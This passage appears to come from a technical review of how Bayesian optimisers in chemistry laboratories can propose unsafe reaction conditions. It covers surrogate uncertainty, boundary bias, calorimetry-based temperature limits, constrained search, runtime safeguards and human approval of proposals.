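With a lengthscale of 40 °C, the same rule proposes about 127 °C, where the mean is 72%, the standard deviation is 11 points and the mixture would overheat by about 86 K. Maximising the mean alone would already give an unsafe proposal, because the mean peaks at 110 °C, which is past the limit. The reward for uncertainty raises the proposed temperature by another 17 °C.

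| Lengthscale | Greedy choice | Expected improvement | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Overheating at the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 82 °C | 90 °C | 95 °C | 20 K |
| 20 °C | 91 °C | 96 °C | 106 °C | 33 K |
| 40 °C | 110 °C | 111 °C | 127 °C | 86 K |
| 80 °C | 140 °C | 140 °C | 140 °C | 156 K |

With the two shorter lengthscales, every rule stays within the safe limit of 100 °C except the upper confidence bound at a lengthscale of 20 °C. With the two longer lengthscales, every rule exceeds the limit. None of the rules takes the limit into account, so the proposals that stay within it do so by luck.

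Better uncertainty estimates do not fix this. Suppose the surrogate with the 20 °C lengthscale is perfectly calibrated, and all its standard deviations are then halved. The rule now behaves as if the multiplier were 1, and its proposal moves from 106 °C back to almost exactly 100 °C. Correcting the overconfidence would move the proposal back out to 106 °C, because an optimistic rule gives higher scores to more uncertain points. Calibrated uncertainty protects the equipment only if another part of the method uses it to avoid uncertain points, as the pessimistic rules in a later section do.

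Expected improvement is less drawn to uncertainty than its formula might suggest. Hvarfner and colleagues analysed the case where the runs are so far apart that they are practically uncorrelated, and a candidate correlates with at most one of them. If the best result $y^*$ lies above the prior mean $m$, and $s$ is the signal standard deviation, the correlation $\rho$ between the next proposal and the best run must satisfy

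$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}} \;\ge\; \frac{y^* - m}{s}.$$

If the best result is one signal standard deviation above the prior mean, $\rho$ is at least 0.54. With a squared-exponential kernel, the next run then lies within 1.1 lengthscales of the best one. The search therefore stays close to the best run and may even explore too little to find the optimum.

However, the bound limits distance in lengthscales, not in degrees, so it does not restrain an input whose lengthscale is so long that it barely affects the surrogate's predictions. In a two-input illustration by Hvarfner and colleagues, one lengthscale was 1.75 times the width of the design space, and the candidates with nearly the highest score formed a line from one boundary to the other. Numerical details of the search for the maximum determine which of these candidates the laboratory would run.

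### Selecting the largest error

When an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate, the outcome is worse than estimated on average, even if the individual estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It arises because the recommended option tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

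If ten reaction conditions all have a true yield of 60%, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest estimate averages about 68%. This is because the largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations. With three conditions, the largest error averages 0.85 standard deviations, and the highest estimate averages about 64%.

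Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that holds for any unbiased estimates. Let $\hat v_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $v_i$ its true value, let $a$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_a - v_a \;\ge\; \hat v_a - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $a$. The right-hand side is zero on average, so the average overestimate of the chosen option is at least zero.

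The analyst can overestimate a condition's yield and still be right to choose it. With three conditions that truly yield 55, 60 and 65% and the same 5-point errors, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time but overestimates the chosen condition's yield by 2.7 points on average. The 2.7-point figure comes from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007); a simulation error in the original article had put it at less than half that.

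The effect matters more for safety when some estimates are worse than others. Suppose nine well-tested conditions each have a true yield of 60% and an error of 1 point, and one untested condition has a true yield of 50% and an error of 15 points. The untested condition has the highest estimate about 22% of the time, and when it does, that estimate is about 20 points too high. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favours the condition the laboratory knows least about, even though the rule contains no reward for uncertainty.

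An optimiser compares far more than ten candidates, but nearby ones share most of their error, so they hardly count separately. Smith and Winkler point out that such positive correlation weakens the optimiser's curse. As a rough guide, a design space with four inputs, each spanning five lengthscales, contains about $5^4 = 625$ regions with nearly independent errors. The largest of 625 independent standard normal errors averages 3.1.

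Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and rank the options by their posterior means. If the prior for the untested condition is 50 ± 10%, a raw estimate of 70 ± 15% shrinks to 56% and no longer beats the tested conditions. A GP does this automatically. Its posterior mean averages over every function consistent with the data, and the data determine which condition has the highest mean, so if the prior mean, kernel and noise are right, the predicted yield at that condition is correct on average, however many candidates the optimiser compared.

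That condition is hard to meet. If the prior in the last example had been 50 ± 30% instead, the estimate would have shrunk only to 66%, and the untested condition would have ranked first. In a real campaign, the lengthscale comes from a handful of runs and the prior mean from convention, so some of the surrogate's errors remain when candidates are compared, and maximisation selects for them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case by fitting a straight line through the origin to data that are sparse at one end of the range. The line slopes upwards, so its optimum is at the sparse end, and the predicted gain there is entirely illusory. This happens even though the model is accurate and calibrated on the historical data, and even if the analyst splits the sample to check the result.

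*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) recorded the same pattern on a large scale. Optimisers and AI agents designed aircraft wings with 38 shape variables. Most methods could query a neural network that predicts a wing's performance in about a second, and all could request up to 32 full flow simulations per search. Of 6,629 requested simulations, 4,009 returned no score. In 2,730 of these cases, the software could not build a computational mesh around the wing. The same procedure built a mesh for 999 of 1,000 wings from the original data set, although the comparison favours those wings because they had all been simulated successfully before. A failed simulation also does not mean that the wing is physically impossible. But the network was trained only on simulations that converged, and it frequently predicted strong performance in regions where the simulations were unreliable.

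Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict failures. A classifier's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, and guessing would give 0.5. The classifiers had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71 on the original data and 0.41 to 0.75 on the optimisers' proposals. A safety check that works on ordinary conditions can therefore fail on the conditions an optimiser selects, so validation should include actual proposals.

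### Why the search goes to edges and corners

In the running example, 70 and 90 °C are both 10 °C from the nearest run. With a lengthscale of 20 °C, the surrogate's standard deviation is 2.6 points at 70 °C but 5.8 points at 90 °C, because 70 °C has runs on both sides and 90 °C has them on only one. The ends of a design space always have runs on only one side, since nobody can run an experiment beyond them.

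The effect compounds with more inputs. The kernel correlates each condition with a neighbourhood around it, and experiments in that neighbourhood reduce the uncertainty at that condition. At a face of the design space, where one input is at its limit, half of the neighbourhood lies outside. At a corner, where every input is at its limit, only $1/2^D$ of the neighbourhood lies inside for $D$ inputs, which is an eighth for three and a sixteenth for four. Corners therefore keep a high variance even when the experiments are evenly spread.

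In *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*, Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026) tested this effect in isolation. They drew 50 random training conditions, computed the surrogate's variance with a fixed kernel, and recorded the distance from the highest-scoring candidate to the nearest face. They repeated this 1,000 times and compared the distances with those of a rule that has no preference, because most of the volume of a many-dimensional cube lies near its surface. The calculation used no yield or other objective, so any preference comes from the geometry and the kernel. A rule that picks the highest variance chose boundary points far more often than the rule with no preference in two, three, four and six dimensions, at every lengthscale they tried.

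The upper confidence bound also includes the mean, which can counteract the pull towards the boundary. To measure this pull, Bånkestad and colleagues used a standard two-input test function that varies in one quadrant and is almost flat elsewhere, with evenly spread starting points and a multiplier of 2. They counted a proposal as near the boundary if its distance from a face was within 5% of the range.

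| Starting points | Near-boundary proposals, upper confidence bound | Near-boundary proposals, variance only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 100% |
| 10 | 40% | 100% |
| 25 | 15% | 100% |

Random choice would give about 16%. By 25 data points the mean outweighed the bias, but many laboratory campaigns begin with five or ten. The percentages come from one function with little to attract the search over most of its area and could be quite different for another function, but the decline with more data is a more general finding.

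In a follow-up, *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026) ran complete searches on an artificial landscape. It has optima of the same shape near a corner, on a face, in the interior and, with three or more inputs, near an edge. One optimum is slightly better than the others. With three inputs, each search started from eight evenly spread points. Corners, where every input is within about 15% of an end of its range, make up 2.5% of the volume but received 60% of the next five evaluations. The interior, which makes up 35% of the volume, received 2%. These shares of the evaluations hardly depended on where the best optimum was.

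These searches used a high multiplier of 4 and a fixed lengthscale for the exploration term. With a multiplier of 1, around nine in ten proposals coincided with the optimum of the posterior mean, and the preference for corners made little difference. A standard version of the search that refits its lengthscale also favoured corners less strongly, but with three inputs it still sampled them eight times more often than expected from their volume.

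In a computer experiment, an uninformative corner point wastes one evaluation. In a reaction with temperature, concentration and time as inputs, one of the eight corners is the hottest, most concentrated and longest run in the design space. Higher temperature and concentration both speed up the release of heat, and a long run allows time for slow decomposition. Half of the corners combine at least two of these extremes. If three of five experiments (60 per cent) fall on different corners at random, the chance that they include the worst corner is three in eight. If yield has risen with temperature so far, the predicted mean also shifts the choice towards higher temperatures.

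### Repairing the boundary bias

*Correcting Boundary Over-Exploration Deficiencies in Bayesian Optimization with Virtual Derivative Sign Observations* (Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the optimum does not lie on the boundary. When the optimiser proposes a point within 1% of the range from a face of the search region, the method adds an artificial observation to the surrogate that performance gets worse towards that face, then generates a new proposal instead of running the experiment. The observation includes only the direction of the slope, because its size is unknown. Its likelihood is not Gaussian, so the software must approximate the posterior instead of using the usual formulas.

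On random three-input functions and on 14 library functions, the method found optima at least as good as those found by the standard search. When the optimum was on the boundary, the basic version did slightly worse than the standard search. An adaptive version, which first checks whether the data support the artificial slope, did as well as the standard search.

The method does less for safety than it appears to. In a design space from 40 to 140 °C, it excludes only the hottest 1 °C, so the optimiser may still run an experiment at 138 °C. Using the artificial observation also means assuming that the yield falls at 140 °C. A chemist may believe that this temperature is dangerous without knowing whether the yield falls there, and a false slope would distort predictions at safe temperatures too.

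Mirrored kernels address the geometry directly by extending the correlation function through reflected copies of the design space, so that a point near a face also correlates with the reflections of nearby runs. When Bånkestad and colleagues tested this on the variance-only rule, it removed 7% of the excess near-boundary choices with two inputs, 12% with three, 15% with four and 28% with six. This supports their explanation of the bias, because changing the neighbourhood shifts the choices in the predicted direction. But mirroring does little to correct the bias, since a reflected run contains no new information about what happens at the edge.

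A more effective approach leaves the surrogate alone and changes the score. Jarl and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, calculate the variance $\bar v(x)$ that a condition would have on average under many evenly spread designs. They then multiply the actual variance by

$$g(x) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\bar v(x_{\text{centre}})}{\bar v(x)}\right),$$

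which is about 1 in the interior and smaller near faces and corners. Their aim was to map a response across the whole design space rather than to find its maximum. With small budgets, they found that always measuring where the variance is highest could be worse than a plan fixed in advance. The weight consistently improved the maps across sixteen synthetic benchmarks and two with real data.

Bånkestad and Sjölund carried the idea over to optimisation. For a quantity to be maximised, their score is

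$$\mu(x) + \beta\,g(x)\,\sigma(x),$$

up to a normalising constant. They compared three choices of $g$. One evens out the expected uncertainty in much the same way as Jarl and colleagues do, one makes purely exploratory choices fall roughly uniformly over the design space, and one favours conditions whose measurement would reduce uncertainty elsewhere. At the earliest checkpoint, all three had come closer to the optimum than the unweighted rule on each of the ten benchmark tasks that they could compare. On a simulated robot-pushing task with four inputs, the advantage lasted to the end of the search. On several other tasks it faded.

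The weights can also make the search worse. When the best optimum of the three-input landscape was near a corner, the unweighted rule reached its neighbourhood in 83% of runs, and the weighted rules in only 17 to 33%. When it was in the interior, the unweighted rule succeeded in 19% of runs and the weighted rules in 50 to 69%. Searching the boundary is therefore a good strategy if the optimum is there, which is plausible for a reaction whose yield still rises with time or temperature at the end of the permitted range. A laboratory that expects this should choose a range whose corners are acceptable to run, and then let the optimiser visit them.

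Weights also don't keep the search away from the boundary permanently. On a four-input function whose optimum lies near the centre, the unweighted rule placed 67% of its first twelve proposals near a face, compared with 27% for the weighted rules. In the last 21 rounds the order reversed, and the unweighted rule placed 32% there, compared with 41 to 49% for the weighted ones. Because the early search had left uncertainty at the boundary, the rules eventually proposed points there. A laboratory that stops after twelve runs might never see these later proposals, but it probably will if it continues to thirty.

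All of these repairs are designed to avoid wasting experiments on the boundary, and their benchmarks measure how quickly the search finds an optimum. The repairs treat the hot and cold ends alike. In the running example, the proposal at 106 °C lies a third of the way in from the hot edge, so a method that only discourages sampling at the edges could easily still propose it.

### An objective without danger

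The optimiser could propose an unsafe experiment even if the surrogate had none of the errors described so far and reproduced the true yield exactly, with no uncertainty. If the true yield peaked at 115 °C, the optimiser would correctly propose that temperature, where the mixture overheats by about 50 K, because the laboratory had asked it only to maximise yield.

Because of this omission, an unsafe run also counts as a success if the vessel survives and the yield is high. If the laboratory runs the experiment at 106 °C and gets a 70% yield, that result raises the predicted yield for similar conditions, and the next proposal may well be hotter.

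A common response is to subtract a penalty from the score of any run that goes wrong. The optimiser then avoids similar conditions, but only after someone has carried out the bad run. A penalty calculated from the settings alone can be applied before the run, but a large enough predicted yield can outweigh it. Limiting which conditions the optimiser may propose avoids both problems, provided that someone knows where to set the limit.

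### Finding the cause of a proposal

A reviewer can separate the causes by changing one part of the calculation at a time and recording where the proposal moves. The results below are for the proposal at 106 °C, with a lengthscale of 20 °C.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for uncertainty | Set the multiplier to zero | The proposal moves to 91 °C |
| Boundary geometry | Replace every yield by the average and keep the kernel | The proposal moves to 140 °C |
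| Falsely high mean | Keep the multiplier at zero and double the lengthscale | The proposal moves from 91 to 110 °C |
| No term for danger | Change the recorded overheating and recalculate | The proposal stays at 106 °C |

In the multiplier test, the greedy choice would have been safe, so this proposal exceeded the limit only because of uncertainty. With a lengthscale of 40 °C, the same test moves the proposal from 127 to 110 °C, which is still unsafe, so lowering the multiplier would not be enough. Expected improvement has no multiplier, so the reviewer can instead compare the proposal with the peak of the posterior mean.

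If all the measured yields are set to the same value, the mean is flat and only the variance determines the proposal. A proposal that stays at the same edge in this test is there because of where the measured points lie in the search range. The proposal at 106 °C moves to the hottest end of the range, so without the differences in measured yield, the optimiser would have proposed an even hotter experiment.

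Selection of errors is harder to detect in a single proposal, because it looks the same as a falsely high mean. The difference emerges over a campaign. Before each run, the laboratory records the predicted mean and standard deviation, and afterwards it computes the standardised error $z$ used in the previous section's hold-out test. If the surrogate's assumptions are right, these errors average zero even though the optimiser chose the conditions. An average well below zero means the surrogate predicts too high at the conditions the search selects. The average of $n$ errors has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so after nine proposals it would have to fall below about −0.67 to be clearly more than chance. The prediction in this test must be the posterior mean, not the optimistic bound, which at 106 °C was 85%, 26 points above the mean.

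## Setting limits that do not depend on the surrogate

An optimiser that can score only permitted conditions cannot propose a forbidden one, however wrong its surrogate is. The laboratory has to fix the limits before the first starting run and should take them from hazard data. If the range of 40 to 140 °C in the running example came from the heating jacket's data sheet, it would contain no information about the mixture.

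### From calorimetry to an upper bound

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets out how a company should study a reaction's hazards. The company first searches the literature, makes a rough estimate of the heat of reaction from bond energies, and checks for reactive groups such as peroxides and nitro compounds. HSE warns that these desk calculations do not replace tests. The company then heats a few milligrams of material in a differential scanning calorimeter to find the temperature at which it decomposes. Next, it works out the worst foreseeable failure, typically lost cooling, a stopped stirrer or a reactant added at the wrong rate. Adiabatic calorimeters, which let almost no heat escape, measure how quickly the mixture would produce heat and gas in a runaway. Finally, the company writes a basis for safe operation, which gives the temperature, cooling and addition time that keep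 the reaction within safe limits.

A conventional study covers one recipe, but an optimiser needs a basis for safe operation that covers its whole design space. If it may change the solvent, the catalyst loading or the ratio of reactants, the tests should include the most hazardous mixture it could make.

The calculation of an upper bound begins with the adiabatic temperature rise, which is how much the mixture would heat itself if no heat escaped:

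$$\Delta T_{\text{ad}} = \frac{Q}{c_p}.$$

Here $Q$ is the heat the reaction releases per kilogram of mixture and $c_p$ is the specific heat capacity. Masaryk University's *Safety lecture* (2020) gives typical heat capacities of 1.8 kJ/(kg·K) for organic solvents and 4.2 kJ/(kg·K) for water. If the reaction in the running example releases 324 kJ/kg in an organic solvent, the temperature rise is 180 K. The same heat would raise the temperature of water by 77 K.

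Engineers add this rise to the process temperature to get the maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction (MTSR). The French reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur defines it as the temperature the mixture can reach if cooling fails, the feed stops immediately and only the intended reaction releases heat. When all the reactants are in the vessel from the start, as we assume here, the MTSR is the set temperature plus the full 180 K.

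The next question is whether the mixture would decompose at that temperature, and the answer depends on time. Gibson (1987) gives the example of a batch that normally stays hot for one hour while someone analyses a sample, but for twelve hours at weekends. Side reactions that are almost dormant over one hour can accelerate to a dangerous level over twelve. Engineers therefore calculate the time to maximum rate, which is how long a decomposing mixture takes to reach its fastest heat release under adiabatic conditions. Purdue University gives the estimate

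$$\text{TMR}_{\text{ad}} = \frac{c_p R\,T^2}{q\,E},$$

where $T$ is the starting temperature in kelvin, $q$ the rate of heat release per kilogram at that temperature, $E$ the activation energy of the decomposition and $R$ the gas constant. The temperature at which this time equals 24 hours goes by the name $T_{D24}$. Suppose it is 270 °C in the example, with an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol. Starting from 290 °C, the staff would have about 12 hours to act, and from 320 °C only about 4.

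The instrument maker NETZSCH states the rule that connects these numbers. According to NETZSCH's *Thermal Risk Assessment in Chemical Processes*, the risk of a runaway is low if the MTSR stays below $T_{D24}$. If it is higher, the decomposition starts during the intended reaction and nobody can avoid the runaway. For the example, the rule gives

$$T + 180 \le 270, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \le 90\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

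In an open vessel, the MTSR should also stay below the boiling point. If the solvent boils at 300 °C, decomposition sets the tighter limit.

The assumption that no heat escapes is pessimistic for a small flask, which loses heat easily. It is much more accurate for a large plant reactor, which has little surface area for its volume. Nowottny gives this as the reason safety assessments usually assume adiabatic conditions. A bound that relies on a flask's cooling may therefore fail when the process moves to a larger vessel.

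The 90 °C bound protects against decomposition after a cooling failure. It does not guarantee that a normal run at 90 °C stays within the separate 25 K limit on overheating. Such a run actually overheats by 16 K, but calculating that in advance would also require the reaction rate and the vessel's cooling capacity.

Some processes need a lower temperature limit as well as an upper one. *Can overcooling a reactor cause a runaway reaction?* (2021) attributes a 1996 explosion in a British dye factory to overcooling. Operators fed one reactant into a batch over about five hours at 30 to 40 °C, as they had done for hundreds of batches. This time the batch overheated to almost 50 °C, so they stopped the feed, cooled the batch to 25 °C and resumed feeding. By the end of the feed, the cooling could no longer control the temperature. A cold mixture reacts slowly, so unreacted material accumulates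 and can later release its heat all at once. A process with a feed therefore needs a lower temperature limit, which should be higher for faster feeds.

### Joint limits

Dilution reduces the heat per kilogram, so a diluted mixture can safely run hotter. Suppose the optimiser may also choose the concentration $c$, between 0.5 and 1 times the original. If the heat is proportional to concentration and $T_{D24}$ does not change, the limit becomes

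$$T + 180\,c \le 270.$$

Separate ranges of 40 to 140 °C for temperature and 0.5 to 1 for concentration would admit the hot, concentrated corner, where the MTSR is 320 °C. To stay safe with separate ranges, the laboratory would have to shrink them. The largest rectangle that satisfies the limit everywhere ends at 110 °C and a concentration of 0.89, and covers 54% of the original design space. The joint limit also excludes the unsafe corner, but keeps 86% of the space.

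Time needs the same treatment, as Gibson's weekend batches show, and so does the choice of solvent. In *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications*, Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues (2022) describe an optimiser that can choose between water and tetrahydrofuran. If both solvents have the same temperature range of 10 to 100 °C, it can propose tetrahydrofuran at 100 °C, which is above the solvent's boiling point of 66 °C. They note that most optimisation packages at the time assumed that settings allowed individually were also allowed in any combination.

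### How the optimiser obeys a known limit

Gryffin, a program by Hickman and colleagues, lets the user write the limits as a short function that takes a set of conditions and returns whether they are allowed. The program draws random candidates and discards those that fail. It then improves the rest in small steps, stopping when the next step would leave the permitted region. In another version, a genetic algorithm combines and mutates candidates, and moves any forbidden one back to the boundary. Gryffin's surrogate is a kernel regression, but the restriction acts only on the search for the highest score, so it works equally well with a GP. The GP package Dragonfly handles limits similarly. On eight test functions with irregular forbidden regions, every method that Hickman and colleagues compared obeyed the limits.

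One of their chemistry cases involves attaching side groups to C₆₀, the football-shaped carbon molecule, in a flow reactor. The optimiser chose a temperature between 100 and 150 °C and two flow rates between 0 and 200 µL/min. The total flow had to be between 10 and 310 µL/min, and neither flow rate could be more than twice the other. These rules exclude about 60% of the flow combinations that the separate ranges would allow, including both pumps at full speed. A neural network trained on real measurements simulated the reactor. Gryffin stayed within all the limits and found cheap, high-yield conditions faster than the other methods.

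In their other case, they searched 1,408 candidate molecules for flow batteries and excluded all but 959, because a model predicted that the rest would be hard to synthesise. An optimiser can enforce such a limit perfectly even when the model behind it is wrong. The 90 °C bound is likewise only as reliable as the calorimetry.

A rule that fixes an exact total must be handled differently, because random candidates almost never satisfy it. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot mixed three dyes with water to a total of 250 µL. The optimiser chose only the dye volumes, with a limit of 250 µL on their sum, and water made up the rest. Qin and colleagues also drew the 12 random starting mixtures from the permitted region, a step that is easy to forget. In the running example, a starting design covering 40 to 90 °C instead of 40 to 140 °C would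 not have included the run at 115 °C.

In three further campaigns on the same robot, the language model Claude Opus 5 chose the mixtures instead. Each time it tested the centre of the design space and then all four corners, each a pure liquid. This is harmless and sensible with food colouring, but a laboratory that works with reactive chemicals still needs limits on the corners if it replaces its optimiser with an AI agent.

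### Why a rejected proposal is not a low yield

A laboratory that enforces a limit by recording a yield of zero for each forbidden proposal is training the optimiser on invented measurements, because those experiments never ran. Wakabayashi and Otsuka distinguish between restricting the acquisition search and writing failures into the data, for example by assigning them a poor score. Assigning a poor score makes sense for an experiment that took place and failed.

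Suppose the laboratory rejects the proposal at 106 °C from the previous section and records a 0% yield there. With a lengthscale of 20 °C and the prior mean still at 50%, the predicted yield at 90 °C drops from 64% to 42%. The peak of the posterior mean moves from 91 to 77 °C, which is below the temperature of a run the laboratory has already done. The surrogate's uncertainty at 106 °C also drops to zero, although the laboratory has run no experiment there.

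If the laboratory instead restricts the search to 90 °C and below, the surrogate does not change, and the optimiser picks the best permitted condition. Eleven of the twelve proposals in the earlier table of lengthscales and acquisition rules become 90 °C. The exception is the greedy rule with the shortest lengthscale, which proposes 82 °C. With a hard bound, the hazard no longer depends on the lengthscale, but the first proposal may well lie exactly on the bound. The laboratory should therefore choose a bound at which it is willing to run immediately. If the thermostat can overshoot by 3 °C, the optimiser's upper limit should be 87 °C.

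### Safeguards during the run

Hazard data can be wrong and equipment can fail, so a campaign also needs protection that acts while the reaction is running. For batch reactors, Margetts (1987) describes an alarm that prompts the operator to intervene if temperature, pressure or fill level passes a preset value. If it passes the safe limit, the system must stop the reaction. The right way to stop depends on the stage of the process. While the vessel is filling or emptying, the system can abandon the sequence and set the valves to their safe positions, but closing valves does not stop a reaction that is already generating heat.

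HSE's list of measures for that case includes emergency cooling, pressure relief, containment, chemicals that inhibit the reaction, and quench systems, which typically dump the mixture into a cold liquid or flood the mixture with it. Whether they help depends on the time available. In the running example, the laboratory might set an alarm at 15 K of overheating and an automatic quench at 20 K. If the mixture is heating by 1 K per minute, the quench has five minutes to work before overheating reaches the 25 K limit. At 10 K per minute, it has thirty seconds. The sensor and the quench should also work without the optimiser's computer, so that a software crash cannot disable them.

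An interrupted run has no valid yield, but it shows that the overheating reached at least 20 K under those conditions. The laboratory should leave the yield blank and keep this lower bound for any model of the constraint.

### Letting a controller hold the limit

A feedback controller can do more than stop a bad run. Krishnamoorthy (2024), in *ECCBO*, proposes a method for continuous plants in which ordinary controllers keep each constrained quantity at a chosen value, and the optimiser chooses only that value. In ECCBO (Bayesian optimisation with embedded constraint control), the optimiser proposes a target $z$ with

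$$z \le g_{\max},$$

and the controller adjusts the settings $u$, such as temperature and feed rate, until the constrained quantity $g(u)$ equals $z$. The unknown constraint becomes a known range for $z$, and no surrogate of the constraint is necessary.

Krishnamoorthy proves that the total violation is zero for any acquisition function. The proof takes two lines because the theorem assumes that every controller eventually reaches its target, and no target lies beyond the limit. Safety therefore depends on the control system instead of the surrogate. This is an advantage in many plants, because engineers have long experience tuning controllers and can test one before the campaign.

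He simulated the method on the Williams–Otto reactor, a standard test problem in which two raw materials, A and B, form valuable products and an unwanted by-product, G. The product stream could contain at most 12% A and 8% G by mass. One controller held G at its target by adjusting the reactor temperature, and another held A at its target by adjusting the feed of B. The optimiser searched targets from 7 to 12% for A and from 7 to 8% for G. At ten hours, the feed of A rose from 1 to 1.9 kg/s, which moved the best operating point to the 12% limit on A. The search converged there without setting a target beyond the limit. When the feed returned to 1 kg/s at 25 hours, the optimiser found the old optimum in one step, because the surrogate already had data for that feed rate.

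The concentration of A briefly exceeded the limit when the feed changed at ten hours. The theorem covers only the steady state, after the controllers have settled. A short excursion may be acceptable for product purity, but a thermal runaway is an accident even if it is brief. In the running example, the temperature peaks and falls within one batch, so there is no steady state and the theorem does not apply. The approach is better suited to a continuous reactor, or to a batch with a slow feed that a controller can throttle when the mixture gets too warm. It also requires a fast measurement of the constrained quantity.

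Krishnamoorthy contrasts these results with an earlier comparison on the same reactor by himself and Doyle. A conventional constrained optimiser, which multiplies each score by the predicted probability of meeting the limits, often chose infeasible setpoints. The plant then operated far beyond the limits until the next update. This is a serious drawback in a continuous process, where the optimiser waits for a steady state before changing anything, so a bad choice can last for hours. *ECCBO* does not repeat the figures from that comparison, so it supports the direction of the finding but not its size. A safe optimiser in the same comparison avoided infeasible setpoints, but it needed a carefully calibrated GP for each constraint.

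### What a human reviewer needs to see

Many laboratories have a person approve each experiment. Approval adds little if the reviewer sees only "90 °C", because the number looks reasonable and the optimiser has usually been right before. For the running example, with a lengthscale of 20 °C, the upper confidence bound and the 90 °C limit, a useful summary would be:

| Information | Proposal at 90 °C |
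|---|---|
| Distance from the data | 10 °C (half a lengthscale) from the nearest run, and hotter than any run so far |
| Predicted yield | 64%, with a standard deviation of 6 points |
| Cause of the proposal | Highest permitted score; without the limit, the optimiser would choose 106 °C |
| Temperature after a cooling failure | 270 °C, equal to the decomposition limit |
| Measured overheating | 4 K at 60 °C and 10 K at 80 °C, against a limit of 25 K |

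A chemist could use the last row to estimate about 16 K of overheating at 90 °C. The cooling-failure temperature leaves no margin, so a careful reviewer might approve 85 °C instead.

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*, Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard along these lines. It displays candidate experiments that trade off four quantities: the predicted amount of product, the standard deviation, the probability of meeting a purity limit, and the expected performance if the actual settings differ slightly from the planned ones. The expert sets a minimum for each quantity and chooses from the candidates that meet them all.

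They tested it on a simulated cell culture with eight inputs. After ten starting runs, few candidates were likely to reach the required purity of 80%, so the expert accepted any with at least a 60% probability of reaching it and chose the five most uncertain of these. After six rounds, the expert raised the threshold to 90% and ran only three experiments. For a hazard, a 60% threshold would allow runs with up to a 40% chance of being dangerous by the surrogate's estimate, and choosing the most uncertain candidates would increase the risk further.

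Stricker and colleagues also simulated four fixed reviewing habits, with five random starts each. A reviewer who always chose the candidate with the best true outcome did best, but real reviewers do not know the true outcomes. One who always chose the candidate with the highest prediction came next, and one who always chose the most uncertain candidate did poorly. The study involved no real hazard and did not measure whether approval prevents unsafe runs. Stricker and colleagues warn that reviewers can introduce their own bias. This applies to safety as well, since a person under pressure for results may approve a proposal without checking it carefully.

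A reviewer who rejects a proposal should also turn the reason into a written limit, so that the next search excludes every condition with the same problem. Otherwise, if the laboratory adds no data, the surrogate stays the same and the optimiser will propose the same condition again or one a fraction of a degree away.

The same division of labour appears in a laboratory where an AI agent plans the campaign. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent connected to a flow-chemistry robot, where it raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% over 23 experiments. The agent writes and revises the optimisation program, but a separate service on the robot's computer checks the conditions in each request against the platform's current limits, rejects requests that do not fit the robot's state, and allows only one campaign at a time. Chemistry cannot start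 until a technician on site has certified that the vials are in the right places. This arrangement is sound because the agent cannot loosen a limit by rewriting its own program. However, the checks described in the paper mostly concern what the robot can do, and a calorimetric bound would protect the laboratory only if someone added it to the platform's limits.

### When the limits exclude the optimum

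Hard limits can exclude the conditions that give the highest yield. One of the test functions that Hickman and colleagues used has its true optimum in the forbidden region, and the best permitted points lie along the boundary. A laboratory can recognise this situation when its best result lies on a limit and the yield is still rising towards that limit.

In the running example, suppose the yield is 66% at 90 °C and would be 70% at 100 °C. The bound then lowers the yield by four percentage points. The laboratory could recover this yield by changing the process. At 94% of the original concentration, a run at 100 °C satisfies the cooling-failure limit, although the overheating in a normal run would still be close to 25 K. Feeding one reactant slowly can lower both the overheating and the MTSR, as long as the reactant is consumed as it arrives. Nomen and Sempere, in *Revisiting Thermal Safety*,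 recommend this general strategy for fine chemicals. Engineers sort processes into five criticality classes by comparing the process temperature, the MTSR, $T_{D24}$ and the boiling point. Nomen and Sempere hold that improving safety always means moving a process to a lower class.

Better measurements can also justify a wider range. If the laboratory had set $T_{D24}$ cautiously from a quick screening test, an adiabatic test might show that the true value is 280 °C, which would raise the bound to 100 °C. The test might instead show 260 °C, which would lower the bound to 80 °C, the temperature of the hottest run so far.

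## Keeping the search close to tested conditions

Some remedies keep the optimiser close to tested conditions by making it less optimistic or shortening its steps. They assume that a reaction behaves much the same under similar conditions. A laboratory can add them to a campaign in minutes because they need neither hazard data nor a model of the constraint.

The table shows the next temperature each rule would propose in the running example if the laboratory had not set the 90 °C bound. Anything above 100 °C is unsafe.

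| Rule | Lengthscale 20 °C | Lengthscale 40 °C | Lengthscale 80 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 106 °C | 127 °C | 140 °C |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 100 °C | 119 °C | 140 °C |
| Mean alone | 91 °C | 110 °C | 140 °C |
| Mean − 2 standard deviations | 80 °C | 95 °C | 133 °C |
| Mean + 2, where the standard deviation is at most 7.5 points | 93 °C | 111 °C | 140 °C |
| Mean + 2, within 10 °C of the best run | 90 °C | 90 °C | 90 °C |
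| Highest worst-case mean if the temperature is off by up to 10 °C | 92 °C | 111 °C | 140 °C |

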